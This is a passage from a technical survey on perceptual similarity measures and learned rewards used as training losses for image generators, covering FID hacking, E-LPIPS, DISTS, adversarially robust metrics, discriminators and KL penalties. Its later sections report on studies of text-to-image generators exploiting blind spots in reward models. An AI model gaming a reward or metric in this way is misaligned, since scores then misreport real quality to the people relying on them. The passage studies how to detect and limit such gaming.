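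The viewers' votes are compatible with the evidence of hacking. When the generator starts out well or the loss combines several different networks, training on the Fréchet distance improves images in ways people can see. With only one network's features and enough optimisation, the same loss produces images that get better scores than real photos but are further from real ones when measured with other networks' features. Combining networks makes exploitation harder because a flaw has to go unpenalised in all of them. But the networks are still frozen, and their blind spots may overlap.

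### When better images raise the distance

In the cases so far, worse images get a better score. A change that improves individual images can also raise the Fréchet distance, an effect Lee and Kim call *sign reversal*.

One example compares images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. More generation steps reduce the numerical error in each image, and stronger guidance makes each image match its prompt more closely. Both changes raise the average ImageReward, a score from a network trained to predict human preferences, but they make FID worse.

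Whether this happens depends on the real photos. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) varied the number of steps from 15 to 50 and compared the results with six datasets. As the images improved, FID fell for two sets of face photos, rose for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed for a set of images chosen for their looks. Trends also differed between datasets with DINOv2 features and with KID, a distance that isn't limited to mean and covariance, so neither Inception nor FID's formula can be the whole explanation.

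To find the cause, Lee and Kim split the distance into directions. Let $T$ be the cheapest way to move the bell curve fitted to the real features onto the one fitted to the generated features. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of that move, and the part of it along a direction $w$ of length 1 is

$$\text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( w^{\top} (x - T(x)) \right)^2 \right]$$

These parts add up to the full distance for any complete set of perpendicular directions. With COCO as the reference, FID was 14.6 at 50 steps, and one of the 2,048 directions contributed 24% of it. Lee and Kim compared this direction with concepts described in words and found that it runs roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. Stable Diffusion's images are less cluttered than COCO photos. As the steps increase from 15 to 50, the gap along this direction grows from 0.58 to 0.69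 standard deviations, which accounts for two thirds of the rise in FID.

Changing the number of steps shifts the average features in a similar way regardless of the dataset. Face photos usually have one subject and a simple composition, so for them this shift brings the generated images closer to the real ones.

The direction's name is only approximate, since a direction built purely from the concept of a simple composition accounts for about two fifths of the rise, not two thirds. ImageReward is a proxy for human preference, and neither study asked people whether the images with more steps looked better.

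In sign reversal, the distance correctly registers that the generated images differ from COCO photos, so the cause isn't a blind spot. People may not mind the difference, or may even like it. Used as a loss, the distance would push a generator towards clutter. More generally, the generator takes on the look of whatever images supply the statistics. When Yang and colleagues post-trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its pictures tended to look like photographs if they used 3 million photos from the web, and like illustrations if they used 60,000 stylised images made by GPT-4o.

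A lower distance can also reflect variety instead of quality. Researchers often measure quality with *precision*, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety with *recall*, the share of real images that the generator's output covers. Lee and Pak found that FID follows recall more closely than precision when the real photos are as varied as ImageNet. FD-loss shows the same tendency, since training the small pixel MeanFlow model on Inception features raised recall from 0.52 to 0.67 and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76. Both are now close to the values for real validation photos (0.66 and 0.75). So some of the large drop in FID probably comes from added variety. Precision also fell slightly in the versions trained on three networks, but viewers preferred those versions to the originals.

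## Redesigning a fixed measure to close blind spots

One way to deal with blind spots is to repair the similarity measure before training starts and then freeze it as usual. Training stays as simple as it is with LPIPS, because only how the distance is calculated changes. Researchers have proposed several repairs since 2019, but few tested the repaired measure as a loss, and one team that did got worse images.

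### Random transformations in E-LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues built E-LPIPS by making four changes to LPIPS:

- The program applies the same random transformation to both images before comparing them. It shifts them by up to seven pixels, may flip them or swap rows with columns, shuffles the colour channels and darkens each channel by a random factor. In about a third of cases it also shrinks them, by a factor of up to eight.
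- The distance covers every convolutional layer and the pixels themselves. LPIPS uses only the last layer at each resolution and no pixels.
- Average pooling replaces max pooling.
- Dropout switches off a random 1% of the responses in each layer.

E-LPIPS is the average distance over all these random choices. If $d$ is the altered LPIPS and $T$ a random transformation, then

$$d_{\text{E}}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\, d(T(x), T(y)) \,\right]$$

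Computing a precise value takes at least 300 evaluations, but training generally needs only one random transformation per step, because the randomness averages out over many steps.

Random shifts close only some blind spots, as the four-pixel example shows. The target is flat grey, with every pixel at 100, and the measure averages pixels 1 and 2 and pixels 3 and 4. The images (0, 200, 200, 0) and (0, 200, 0, 200) both get a distance of zero. Suppose that half of the time the program first shifts both the target and the image being compared with it by one pixel, wrapping around at the edge, so that the pairs are 2 with 3 and 4 with 1. In the first image these pairs average 200 and 0, which gives a distance of 20,000, or 10,000 on average over both cases. In the second image every pair still averages 100, so no shift exposes the stripes. Adding the squared errors of the individual pixels to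 the measure does expose them, because those errors total 40,000 and even a weight of 0.01 gives a distance of 400.

The same reasoning applies to small changes in general. The Hessian of the averaged distance is

$$H_{\text{E}} = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\, T^{\top} H_{T(x_0)}\, T \,\right]$$

where $H_{T(x_0)}$ is the Hessian of $d$ at the transformed image. None of the terms can be negative, so a change is invisible to the average only if it is invisible under every transformation.

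To find out which changes matter, Kettunen and colleagues repeated their A1 attack, which pulls an image as far as possible from a photo without raising the measured distance. They added the changes one after another:

| Version of the measure | Pixel distance from the photo (anchor = 1) |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| All layers and average pooling added | 14.5 |
| Shifts, rotations and swaps added | 10.8 |
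| Colour changes added | 6.3 |
| Rescaling added | 4.6 |
| Dropout added (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Every step helped, but a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a more important change, because each drop depends on the changes already in place.

The curvature also improved. Relative to the mean, the largest eigenvalue fell from 4,540 to 375 and the smallest rose about 1,500-fold, and the condition number fell from 112 million to 25,600. In the earlier rough calculation, more than 99% of the error remained along LPIPS's flattest direction, but with E-LPIPS less than a millionth would remain. The smallest eigenvalue comes from a simplified version of E-LPIPS on small images, with no dropout and only 256 fixed transformations, and Kettunen and colleagues expect the full version to do better.

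These changes did not reduce agreement with human judgments. On the 2AFC data, E-LPIPS scored 69.16%, compared with 68.65% for LPIPS with VGG and 70.07% for LPIPS with SqueezeNet.

Kettunen and colleagues tested E-LPIPS as a training loss by training a network with 10 million parameters to remove noise from photos and to enlarge them fourfold. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results than LPIPS, both numerically and visually, but the differences were small on average. Its clearest benefit was avoiding the poor solutions that LPIPS sometimes led to. So most of the blind spots that A1 uses probably did little harm in these two tasks, where the input already contains a lot of information about the right answer.

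### Why averaging protects a distance

Random transformations don't protect classifiers, because an attacker can average the gradient over many transformations and find a change to the image that works under most of them. Kettunen and colleagues attacked E-LPIPS in the same way, and it was much more robust.

They attribute the difference to how many values the attacker has to control. An attacker can mislead a classifier by changing only the responses in its output layer, for example by raising the score for "cat" above the score for "dog", but misleading a feature distance requires control over the responses in all the layers it compares. They call their evidence preliminary, but the algebra above supports this explanation, at least for blind spots, because in a sum of squared differences a mismatch in one layer or under one transformation can't cancel a mismatch in another.

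Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, doubt that the protection is real, because similar averaging has failed for classifiers. In their study of attacks, Ghildyal and Liu made imperceptible changes to images to mislead the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tried the same images on other measures, including E-LPIPS. The strongest attack reversed 33% of the choices that E-LPIPS had got right, compared with 43% for LPIPS with VGG. But an attack that used only slight warping reversed 21% for E-LPIPS and 6% for LPIPS with VGG.

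E-LPIPS isn't especially tolerant of small shifts either. In Ghildyal and Liu's one-pixel shift test, it changed its choice in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for LPIPS with AlexNet. E-LPIPS shifts both images together, so a one-pixel offset between them remains after every transformation. All of these tests concern oversensitivity, however, and a generator is more likely to exploit blind spots.

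### DISTS keeps the pixels

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) built DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) from the features of VGG and added the input image as an extra layer. Including the pixels guarantees that the map from images to features is one-to-one. E-LPIPS also includes the pixels, as one of several repairs.

For each channel, DISTS computes the two factors of the SSIM formula from the channel's responses, but over the whole image instead of a small window. If $l$ is the factor that compares averages and $s$ the one that compares contrast and structure, the distance is

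$$D = 1 - \sum_{\text{channels}} \left( \alpha\, l + \beta\, s \right)$$

where each channel has its own positive weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and all the weights add up to 1.

On the pixel layer, $s$ equals 1 only if the difference between the two images has zero variance, so the images can differ only by a constant. $l$ equals 1 only if their averages match, which forces that constant to be zero. $D$ is therefore zero only for identical images.

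DISTS deliberately tolerates changes in texture by comparing only average responses in the term $l$. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights jointly to match human ratings of distorted photos and to give a small distance between two crops of the same texture. They kept every weight on the pixel layer at 0.02 or above so that the fitting couldn't drop that layer from the measure.

The third change reduces aliasing by replacing max pooling. DISTS instead squares the responses, blurs them, takes the square root and only then skips positions.

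DISTS succeeds in the test of recovering an image from random noise, while LPIPS recovered most of the structure and detail but left visible artifacts. On the 2AFC data, DISTS scored 68.9%, about the same as LPIPS, without being fitted to that data. When ten people ranked altered textures, the rank correlation with their rankings was 0.91 for DISTS and 0.39 for LPIPS.

Of the redesigned measures, DISTS also has the best record as a training loss, based on its results in the comparison of 11 losses. It isn't clear that the one-to-one map explains this, though, because LPIPS performed almost as well without any such guarantee. Suzuki (2021), in *Learned Image Compression With Super Resolution Residual Modules and DISTS Optimization*, used a measure based on DISTS to train the main decoder of a compression system, but also changed other parts of the system.

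The guarantee can be very weak. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to a photo whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 lowers $s$ on the pixel layer only to 0.995. With the minimum weight of 0.02 on each of the three colour channels, this adds about 0.0003 to $D$. If the noise covers only 1% of the photo, it adds about 0.000003. Any meaningful penalty has to come from the VGG layers, where the original blind spots were.

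A later version, A-DISTS, deals with part of this problem by comparing small regions instead of whole images. In *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the ratio of variance to mean in the VGG responses to estimate how likely each region is to be texture. The measure gives more weight to averages in regions that look like texture and to exact structure elsewhere. For use as a loss, the researchers suggest making these estimates from the real image alone, which also prevents a generator from altering its output to change how strictly the measure treats a region. They report competitive results for networks that enlarge photos.

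### Blurring before skipping positions

Ghildyal and Liu kept the LPIPS formula but changed the network that computes its features. Their shift-tolerant LPIPS blurs the network's responses before each downsampling step. In AlexNet, they also reduced the stride of the first layer from 4 to as little as 1. With VGG on 256×256-pixel images, blurring alone reduced the share of the metric's choices that a one-pixel shift reversed from 3.01% to 0.66%. The metric's agreement with human judgments stayed at about 70%.

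Blurring before downsampling can close one blind spot and open another. In the earlier aliasing example, a layer that takes every fourth pixel gives the same output for a wave repeating every 5 pixels as for one repeating every 20. If the target has the coarse wave and the generator produces the fine one, the layer registers no error. Blurring first nearly erases the fine wave but not the coarse one, so the error shows up. If the target is flat grey, however, the fine wave is penalized without blurring because it shows up as a coarse one. Blurring removes most of that penalty, so the generator can keep the wave.

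In a real network this loss is only partial. Filters and rectification come before the blur, so a filter that responds to the fine wave still has a positive average response after it. Later layers can therefore detect the pattern but not its exact position, which is another reason to include early, full-resolution layers in the distance measure.

Ghildyal and Liu judged the result by agreement with people and tolerance of shifts, so its value as a training loss is unknown.

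### Training a measure to resist tiny changes

Other repairs use defences from image classification, with the aim of making a measure whose score can't change much when somebody alters an image imperceptibly.

R-LPIPS uses adversarial training. At each step, the program looks for the tiny change to one of the altered copies that most disrupts its prediction of which copy people chose, then adjusts the LPIPS weights to predict well despite that change. On the outputs of networks that enlarge photos, agreement with people rose from 58.9% to 63.3% under attack, and rose slightly without an attack. On traditional distortions such as noise and blur, agreement without an attack fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. The procedure adjusts weights on existing AlexNet channels, so it can't restore anything those channels have lost.

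Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, wanted a guarantee. They trained a network $f$ that is *1-Lipschitz*, which means that its features never move further than the image does:

$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Changing one image by $\delta$ therefore changes its distance from any other image by at most $\lVert \delta \rVert$. The network learned to imitate DreamSim, a measure that combines three large image encoders. Its training also varied brightness, contrast and colour at random and rewarded features that stayed the same, so that the network would focus on what a picture shows. Reducing sensitivity to these changes makes the measure less suitable for training a decoder.

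LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of examples in a test of mostly high-level similarity, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Under an attack with a total pixel change of 2 (where each value runs from 0 to 1), agreement fell to 72.2% for LipSim and 0.9% for DreamSim.

The 2025 work on CLIP did better on both counts. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, further trained CLIP's image encoder so that a slightly altered photo gets nearly the same features as the original encoder gives the clean photo:

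$$\min_{\phi} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \; \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

Under the limit, each pixel value can change by up to 4 levels out of 255. For one version of CLIP, agreement with people on the high-level test rose from 87.2% to 90.6%, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 74.3%. Agreement on the 2AFC data behind LPIPS also rose, from 68.2% to 74.0%. These figures count matches with a single correct answer per example, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 2AFC scores. Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra training suppresses fragile features that have little to do with what a picture shows.

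In a test closer to how a generator learns, they also started with a plain grey image and adjusted it until its features matched those of a photo. This produced only noise with ordinary CLIP, but robust CLIP gave a picture with the right content. This kind of training therefore seems to make deep features less blind to large changes, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier to recognise.

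### The negative result in super-resolution

In *Evaluating Robust Perceptual Losses for Image Reconstruction*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2022) trained networks to enlarge photos. The networks tended to produce more artifacts when the loss was built on an adversarially trained network than when it was built on an ordinary one. They had expected the loss from the adversarially trained network to match human vision better.

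This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it isn't strong. Uelwer and colleagues couldn't find a reliable way to measure the artifacts. Their work also predates the robust CLIP measures, which nobody seems to have tried as a loss for super-resolution.

Both findings could be right, because Croce and colleagues' matching test only checks whether a picture has the right content, whereas super-resolution depends on fine detail. A checkerboard that makes pixels alternately 4 levels brighter and 4 levels darker falls within the limit in their formula, so training teaches the encoder to ignore it. People may well notice such a pattern in a clear sky. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the better agreement on the 2AFC data, which includes noisy patches, counts somewhat against it.

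### Tiny changes and large blind spots

In theory, resistance to tiny changes and sensitivity to large ones are separate properties. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this with a linear map $A$. The largest singular value of $A$, which is the most it stretches any direction, determines how far a small change in the input can move the output. The smallest singular value and the directions that $A$ sends to zero determine how much the input can change with little or no effect on the output. The largest and smallest singular values can change independently.

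Suppose a measure has just two directions and squares the stretched change:

| Measure | Stretch factors | Score for a change of 1 in the steep direction | Score for a change of 1 in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 and 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Largest stretch capped at 1 | 1 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Original plus 0.1 × squared pixel error | – | 100.1 | 0.1001 |

Capping how much a small change to an image can change its features makes the measure 100 times less sensitive to an attack, but the measure remains just as insensitive to changes along the flat direction. Adding a pixel term makes it respond to those changes but doesn't reduce its sensitivity to the attack. LipSim's guarantee is a cap of this kind, so even a network that gives every image the same features would satisfy it.

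The cap indirectly helps errors in the flat direction shrink faster. The steepest direction limits the step size, so lowering its score from 100 to 1 allows steps 100 times as large. E-LPIPS improved both ends of the range, which may be why it helped at least a little as a loss.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that classifiers trained to resist small changes can become too invariant, giving the same label to images that people would label differently. But this result covers only the classifier's final decisions. Feature distances use the feature layers, where networks without such training are often the ones that are too invariant, so the theory doesn't settle whether a robust network makes a better loss.

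### Weak directions in a frozen measure

Suppose a redesign gives a positive weight to every image change. The earlier capacity example shows how little this may achieve. If the measure gives colour the weight $w$, training ends at a colour error of $10/(1+w)$, with these results:

| Weight on colour | Colour error | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 83 |
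| 0.5 | 6.7 | 56 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 50 |

Going from 0 to 0.01 makes the measure one-to-one but improves the result by only 2%. Most of the benefit comes from getting the weights roughly right. The invertible encoder trained without noise, which failed badly as a loss, is a real example of a one-to-one map with the wrong emphasis.

Getting every weight right is hard, because human ratings cover so few of the possible directions and several frozen networks can underweight the same ones. E-LPIPS has the same problem despite its randomness, because the transformation varies from step to step but the average over all transformations is fixed. If a generator picks up a grid pattern that this average barely penalises, the penalty for that pattern will stay just as small throughout training.

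## Adding a discriminator or letting the measure adapt

Researchers can address flaws that a frozen measure underweights by adding a second signal that detects them or by letting the measure change while the generator trains.

### The three-term loss

The loss that Dosovitskiy and Brox used in 2016 adds two other signals to a feature distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{feat}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} + \lambda_{\text{img}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

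The first two terms are the feature distance and the squared pixel error. The third comes from a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log D(\hat y)$, which steers it towards the most realistic of the many images that share a photo's features.

To find out what each term does, Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms from the loss of a generator that rebuilds photos from a late layer of AlexNet:

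| Terms in the loss | Result |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Blurred, because the generator averages over the possible photos |
| Pixels and discriminator | Sharp, but the objects aren't the ones in the photo |
| Features and pixels | Very noisy |
| Features and discriminator | Good, but with artifacts at the image borders and less stable training |
| All three | Best |

The second row shows why a discriminator can't replace the similarity measure. It checks whether an image looks real, so any realistic picture that roughly fits the blurry prediction is acceptable. In the third row, the pixel term wasn't enough to suppress the noise that the features miss, although feature and pixel losses work well together in the recent generators described earlier. The task here was harder because the late layer leaves much of the photo undetermined.

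The normalised pixel error rose from 46% with the pixel term alone to 55% with all three terms, while the error in AlexNet's features fell from 79% to 48%. Blau and Michaeli argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the outputs become more realistic. To prevent overfitting, the training program paused the discriminator's updates whenever the discriminator's loss fell below about a tenth of the generator's adversarial loss.

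### Why an opponent can catch up

A discriminator differs from a fixed measure because its penalty depends on what the generator currently does. If a kind of image makes up a share $p$ of the real photos and $q$ of the generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it the probability

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 real photos has a faint grid pattern, and the discriminator looks only at whether the pattern is there. The generator's loss is then as follows:

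| Share of generated images with the grid | Loss for an image with the grid | Loss for an image without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 4.62 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 6.80 | 0.10 |

The loss does not penalise the grid while it is as rare in generated images as in real photos. Once the grid is common, the loss is much lower for images without it. This makes the loss well suited to correcting the kind of flaw that training against a fixed measure tends to produce, which is a pattern repeated in nearly every image.

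The table assumes a discriminator that has already learned to detect the grid. A real discriminator needs a suitable design and time to learn, and the generator keeps changing in the meantime. Dosovitskiy and Brox note that such training often oscillates, diverges or leaves the generator producing only part of the variety in the data.

### ProxIQA and the retrained imitation

An adapting measure can also be useful when the target score is fixed. Netflix's video score VMAF can't serve directly as a loss, so in *ProxIQA*, Chen, Bampis and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to imitate it on still images and used that network to train a compression network.

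This failed badly when they froze the imitation first. Its predicted scores quickly approached 100 while the true scores stayed much lower. One compressed image had a predicted VMAF of 97.74 and a true VMAF of 5.35. The imitation had learned from existing collections of distorted images, and the compressor produced distortions unlike any of them.

The remedy was to alternate between two updates:

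1. Hold the imitation fixed, and update the compressor to raise the predicted score, reduce the pixel error and use fewer bits.
2. Hold the compressor fixed, compute the true VMAF of the images it has just produced, and update the imitation to predict those scores.

Every image that the imitation scores wrongly thus becomes training data for it, and the predicted and true scores soon agreed closely. On three sets of images, the compressor needed 22% to 24% fewer bits than one trained on squared pixel error to reach the same VMAF. Chen and colleagues also had 41 people compare pairs of compressed images made from ten photos. At equal quality as judged by these viewers, the saving ranged from 9% to 32.3% and averaged 17.7%, so most of the gain in the score was visible to people.

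The pixel term mattered here too. In a test with SSIM, which can serve as a loss without an imitation, a compressor trained without a pixel term used 29% fewer bits at equal SSIM, but it damaged the colours and needed more than twice as many bits for the same pixel accuracy. A compressor trained with the pixel term used 22% fewer bits at equal SSIM and 15% more for the same pixel accuracy.

Retraining only makes the imitation match VMAF more closely. Even a perfect imitation would share VMAF's weaknesses, such as rewarding exaggerated contrast. A discriminator doesn't have this limit, because it learns from real photos instead of from another score.

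### AdvFD

Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to the Fréchet distance. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the FD-loss on three frozen networks (Inception, SigLIP 2 and MAE) and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Training alternates between two steps:

- In the *G-step*, all the feature networks stay fixed, and the generator reduces the Fréchet distance on the frozen networks plus a weighted distance on the trainable one.
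- In the *D-step*, the generator stays fixed, and the trainable network changes its features so as to increase the distance between real and generated images. This happens after every second generator step.

A trainable network can get around blind spots in the formula as well as in the features. In the earlier example, where a feature $f$ is 0 for cats and 2 for dogs, a bell curve between the two got a perfect score. If the network learns to output $|f - 1|$ instead, the output is exactly 1 for every real photo. For the generated images, it has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the distance rises from 0 to about 0.4.

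But the network can increase the distance more easily by multiplying all its features by a constant $c > 1$. The means and standard deviations then grow by a factor of $c$, and the Fréchet distance grows by $c^2$. In the earlier example with means of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, multiplying the feature by 10 raises the distance from 2 to 200, although the network detects no new difference between the images.

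*Whitening* removes this incentive. It rescales the features $\psi(x)$ using the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ of the real images' features:

$$\bar\psi(x) = \left( \psi(x) - \mu_r \right) \left( \Sigma_r + \epsilon I \right)^{-1/2}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$, here 0.001, avoids division by values close to zero. For a single feature, whitening subtracts the real mean and divides by the real standard deviation. After whitening, the generated images in the example have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, against 0 and 1 for the real ones, and the distance is 0.5. Multiplying the original feature by 10 doesn't change this distance. With many features, whitening also stops the network from gaining by stretching some combination of them. In practice, the protection is only approximate, because the program estimates the real statistics with a running average that lags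 behind the network.

### What the trainable network adds

The table shows results for JiT-B. As before, the last two columns give average distances relative to those of real validation photos, and the held-out networks are ConvNeXt-V2, DINOv2 and CLIP.

| Training | FID | Six networks | Three held-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
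| AdvFD with the added Inception frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD with the added Inception starting from random weights | 0.85 | 5.69 | 7.63 |
| FD-loss with PatchGAN | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss with DMD | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |

AdvFD reduces the held-out average by 29%, so the improvement isn't confined to the networks in the loss. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because the longer plain FD-loss run described earlier took the same time and made the scores worse. Without whitening, the trainable network's features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded badly.

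PatchGAN is a discriminator that scores small patches of an image separately, and DMD adds a different kind of trainable critic. PatchGAN improved only FID. Gao and colleagues describe DMD's gains on the held-out networks as limited, but the drop from 8.45 to 6.75 is a fifth, not so far behind AdvFD's. DMD's main drawback is its much worse FID. AdvFD is also somewhat sensitive to the weight of its trainable term. Doubling the weight from its best value, 0.10, to 0.20 raised the six-network average from 3.92 to 5.46, nearly as high as without the term.

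Gao and colleagues use Inception as the discriminator, even though its features are the ones that generators exploit most readily. They argue that the problem comes from freezing it. A frozen Inception is always insensitive to the same directions, while a trainable one can give them more weight once the generator's errors collect there. Starting from the trained weights helps because the network already has useful features to adjust. SigLIP 2 and MAE worked less well as discriminators, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their weaker response to fine texture.

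The frozen row fits this explanation only partly. FID got worse and the held-out average hardly moved, whereas exploiting the frozen copy should have improved FID and made the held-out average much worse. Calculated from the averages, the mean ratio for SigLIP 2 and MAE rose from about 3.6 to 19.5, so the extra frozen network seems mainly to have pulled training away from the other two networks in the loss. The comparison shows that the added network has to be trainable to help, but it doesn't show why.

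The gains were larger for JiT than for pixel MeanFlow, which had less room to improve after training with FD-loss. For the largest models, the held-out average fell from 4.44 to 2.93 with JiT and from 2.69 to 2.50 with pixel MeanFlow. All of this evidence comes from Fréchet distances and selected sample images, and nobody has asked viewers to compare AdvFD with FD-loss.

### Learned rewards for text-to-image systems

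Developers often train text-to-image systems further with a *reward model*, a network that scores how good an image is for a given prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of images. Unlike a distance, which is smallest when the output matches a target image, a reward has no target, so a flawed image can score higher than every good one.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. In a common version called GRPO, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The strength and direction of the push for image $i$ depend on

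$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R$ stands for the scores in the group. The generator never receives the reward's derivatives, so one might hope that it wouldn't find the reward's blind spots.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that the image generator Janus-Pro exploited blind spots in the rewards used to train it. They trained it separately on HPS (a model of human preferences), an object detector, and a language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and then on HPS and the detector together. HPS led to garish colours, and the other two single rewards led to simple scenes centred on one object. Duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and objects merging into one another appeared under every reward, including the combination. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse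 after about 1,200 steps.

The likely reason is that the reward models can't detect such flaws. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with artifacts in only one of the two. They then checked which image each model scored higher, counting a tie as half.

| Reward model | Correct |
|---|---|
| HPS | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| Object detector | 58% |
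| ArtifactReward | 80% |

Guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own measure, ArtifactReward, uses a general vision-language model to detect unrealistic artifacts in images. They tuned its instructions on about 200 images, which gave it an advantage in this test. Adding it to HPS raised the realism of Janus-Pro's images from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered their aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o assigned these scores in place of human raters. ArtifactReward also stays fixed during training, so a generator could learn to exploit its blind spots too.

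### Retraining the reward

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model during training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 using PickScore, another model of human preferences, as the reward, and collected reference images from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the generated images scored higher on average than the references, which the researchers treated as a sign of exploitation, the training program retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two sets apart. *AdaGen* (2026) also trains a reward model alongside its generator, partly because FID can't score a single image.

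Training raised Stable Diffusion 3's PickScore by almost the same amount with either reward, from 21.70 to 22.82 with the fixed one and 22.78 with the retrained one. Yet when 12 expert evaluators compared the two resulting models, the one trained with the retrained reward won on image quality 70% of the time. A model can therefore reach a high PickScore without the flaws that training on a fixed PickScore tends to produce.

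A second experiment compares fixed and adaptive measures more directly. Mao and colleagues trained one generator to produce images whose DINOv2 features were similar to those of reference images. They trained another using a small classifier on top of frozen DINOv2, which learned to tell references from generated images. Human evaluators preferred the second generator in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. This is the best human evidence that an adaptive measure beats a fixed one built on the same features, but the two rewards differ in more than adaptation. The similarity score compares each image with references for its prompt, while the classifier only judges whether the image looks like a reference.

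The version with the classifier also won more than 70% of comparisons, on both quality and aesthetics, against one trained directly on reference images, so imitating Qwen-Image doesn't fully explain the result either.

### Limiting drift from the original model

A different defence leaves the reward alone and keeps the generator close to where it started. The training objective subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution of images has moved from the original one. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of image $x$, the best solution is

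$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose a flawed image scores 0.1 higher than a good one but was originally 1,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.01$, the exponential multiplies the flawed image's relative likelihood by about 22,000, making it about 22 times as likely as the good one. With $\beta = 0.04$, the factor is only about 12, so the flawed image stays rare. The penalty works best against flaws that the original model almost never produced, but it also keeps good images rare if the original model rarely produced them.

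He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *GARDO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, which automatically checks whether an image has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. They did not use HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences, in the training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
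| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose while the held-out score and the variety of the images fell sharply. The penalty prevented this but almost halved the gain in GenEval. It also limited the generator's ability to draw more objects than it had trained on. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, the generator drew ten objects correctly 28% of the time without a penalty and 9% of the time with $\beta = 0.04$.

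GARDO tries to avoid this drawback by penalising only about 10% of the images, those that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models. It also periodically replaces the original model with a recent version of the generator, so the generator can keep changing, and it gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group. GARDO reached the full GenEval score and drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time. The paper presents this as avoiding the trade-off, but the HPSv3 score still ended below its original value and below the score with a plain penalty.

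Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, the two models used to decide which images to penalise, scored the image without artifacts higher in only 42% and 68% of Hong and colleagues' pairs, respectively. If all the reward models give a high score to an image with an artifact, their scores agree and the image is not penalised.

A penalty lowers the final score much more in some studies than in others. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) lists results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in which adding a penalty lowered PickScore only from 23.41 to 23.31. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, PickScore reached 21.84 with a penalty and 22.82 without one, so the penalty prevented nearly all of the improvement. They found the penalty's strength hard to set, because a strong penalty blocks learning and a weak one doesn't prevent exploitation.

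He and colleagues also found a small fault in GRPO itself. When all the images in a group score nearly the same, dividing by the standard deviation turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. Leaving out the division helped slightly, raising the HPSv3 score from 6.73 to 6.91 in the runs without a penalty.

### Stopping early

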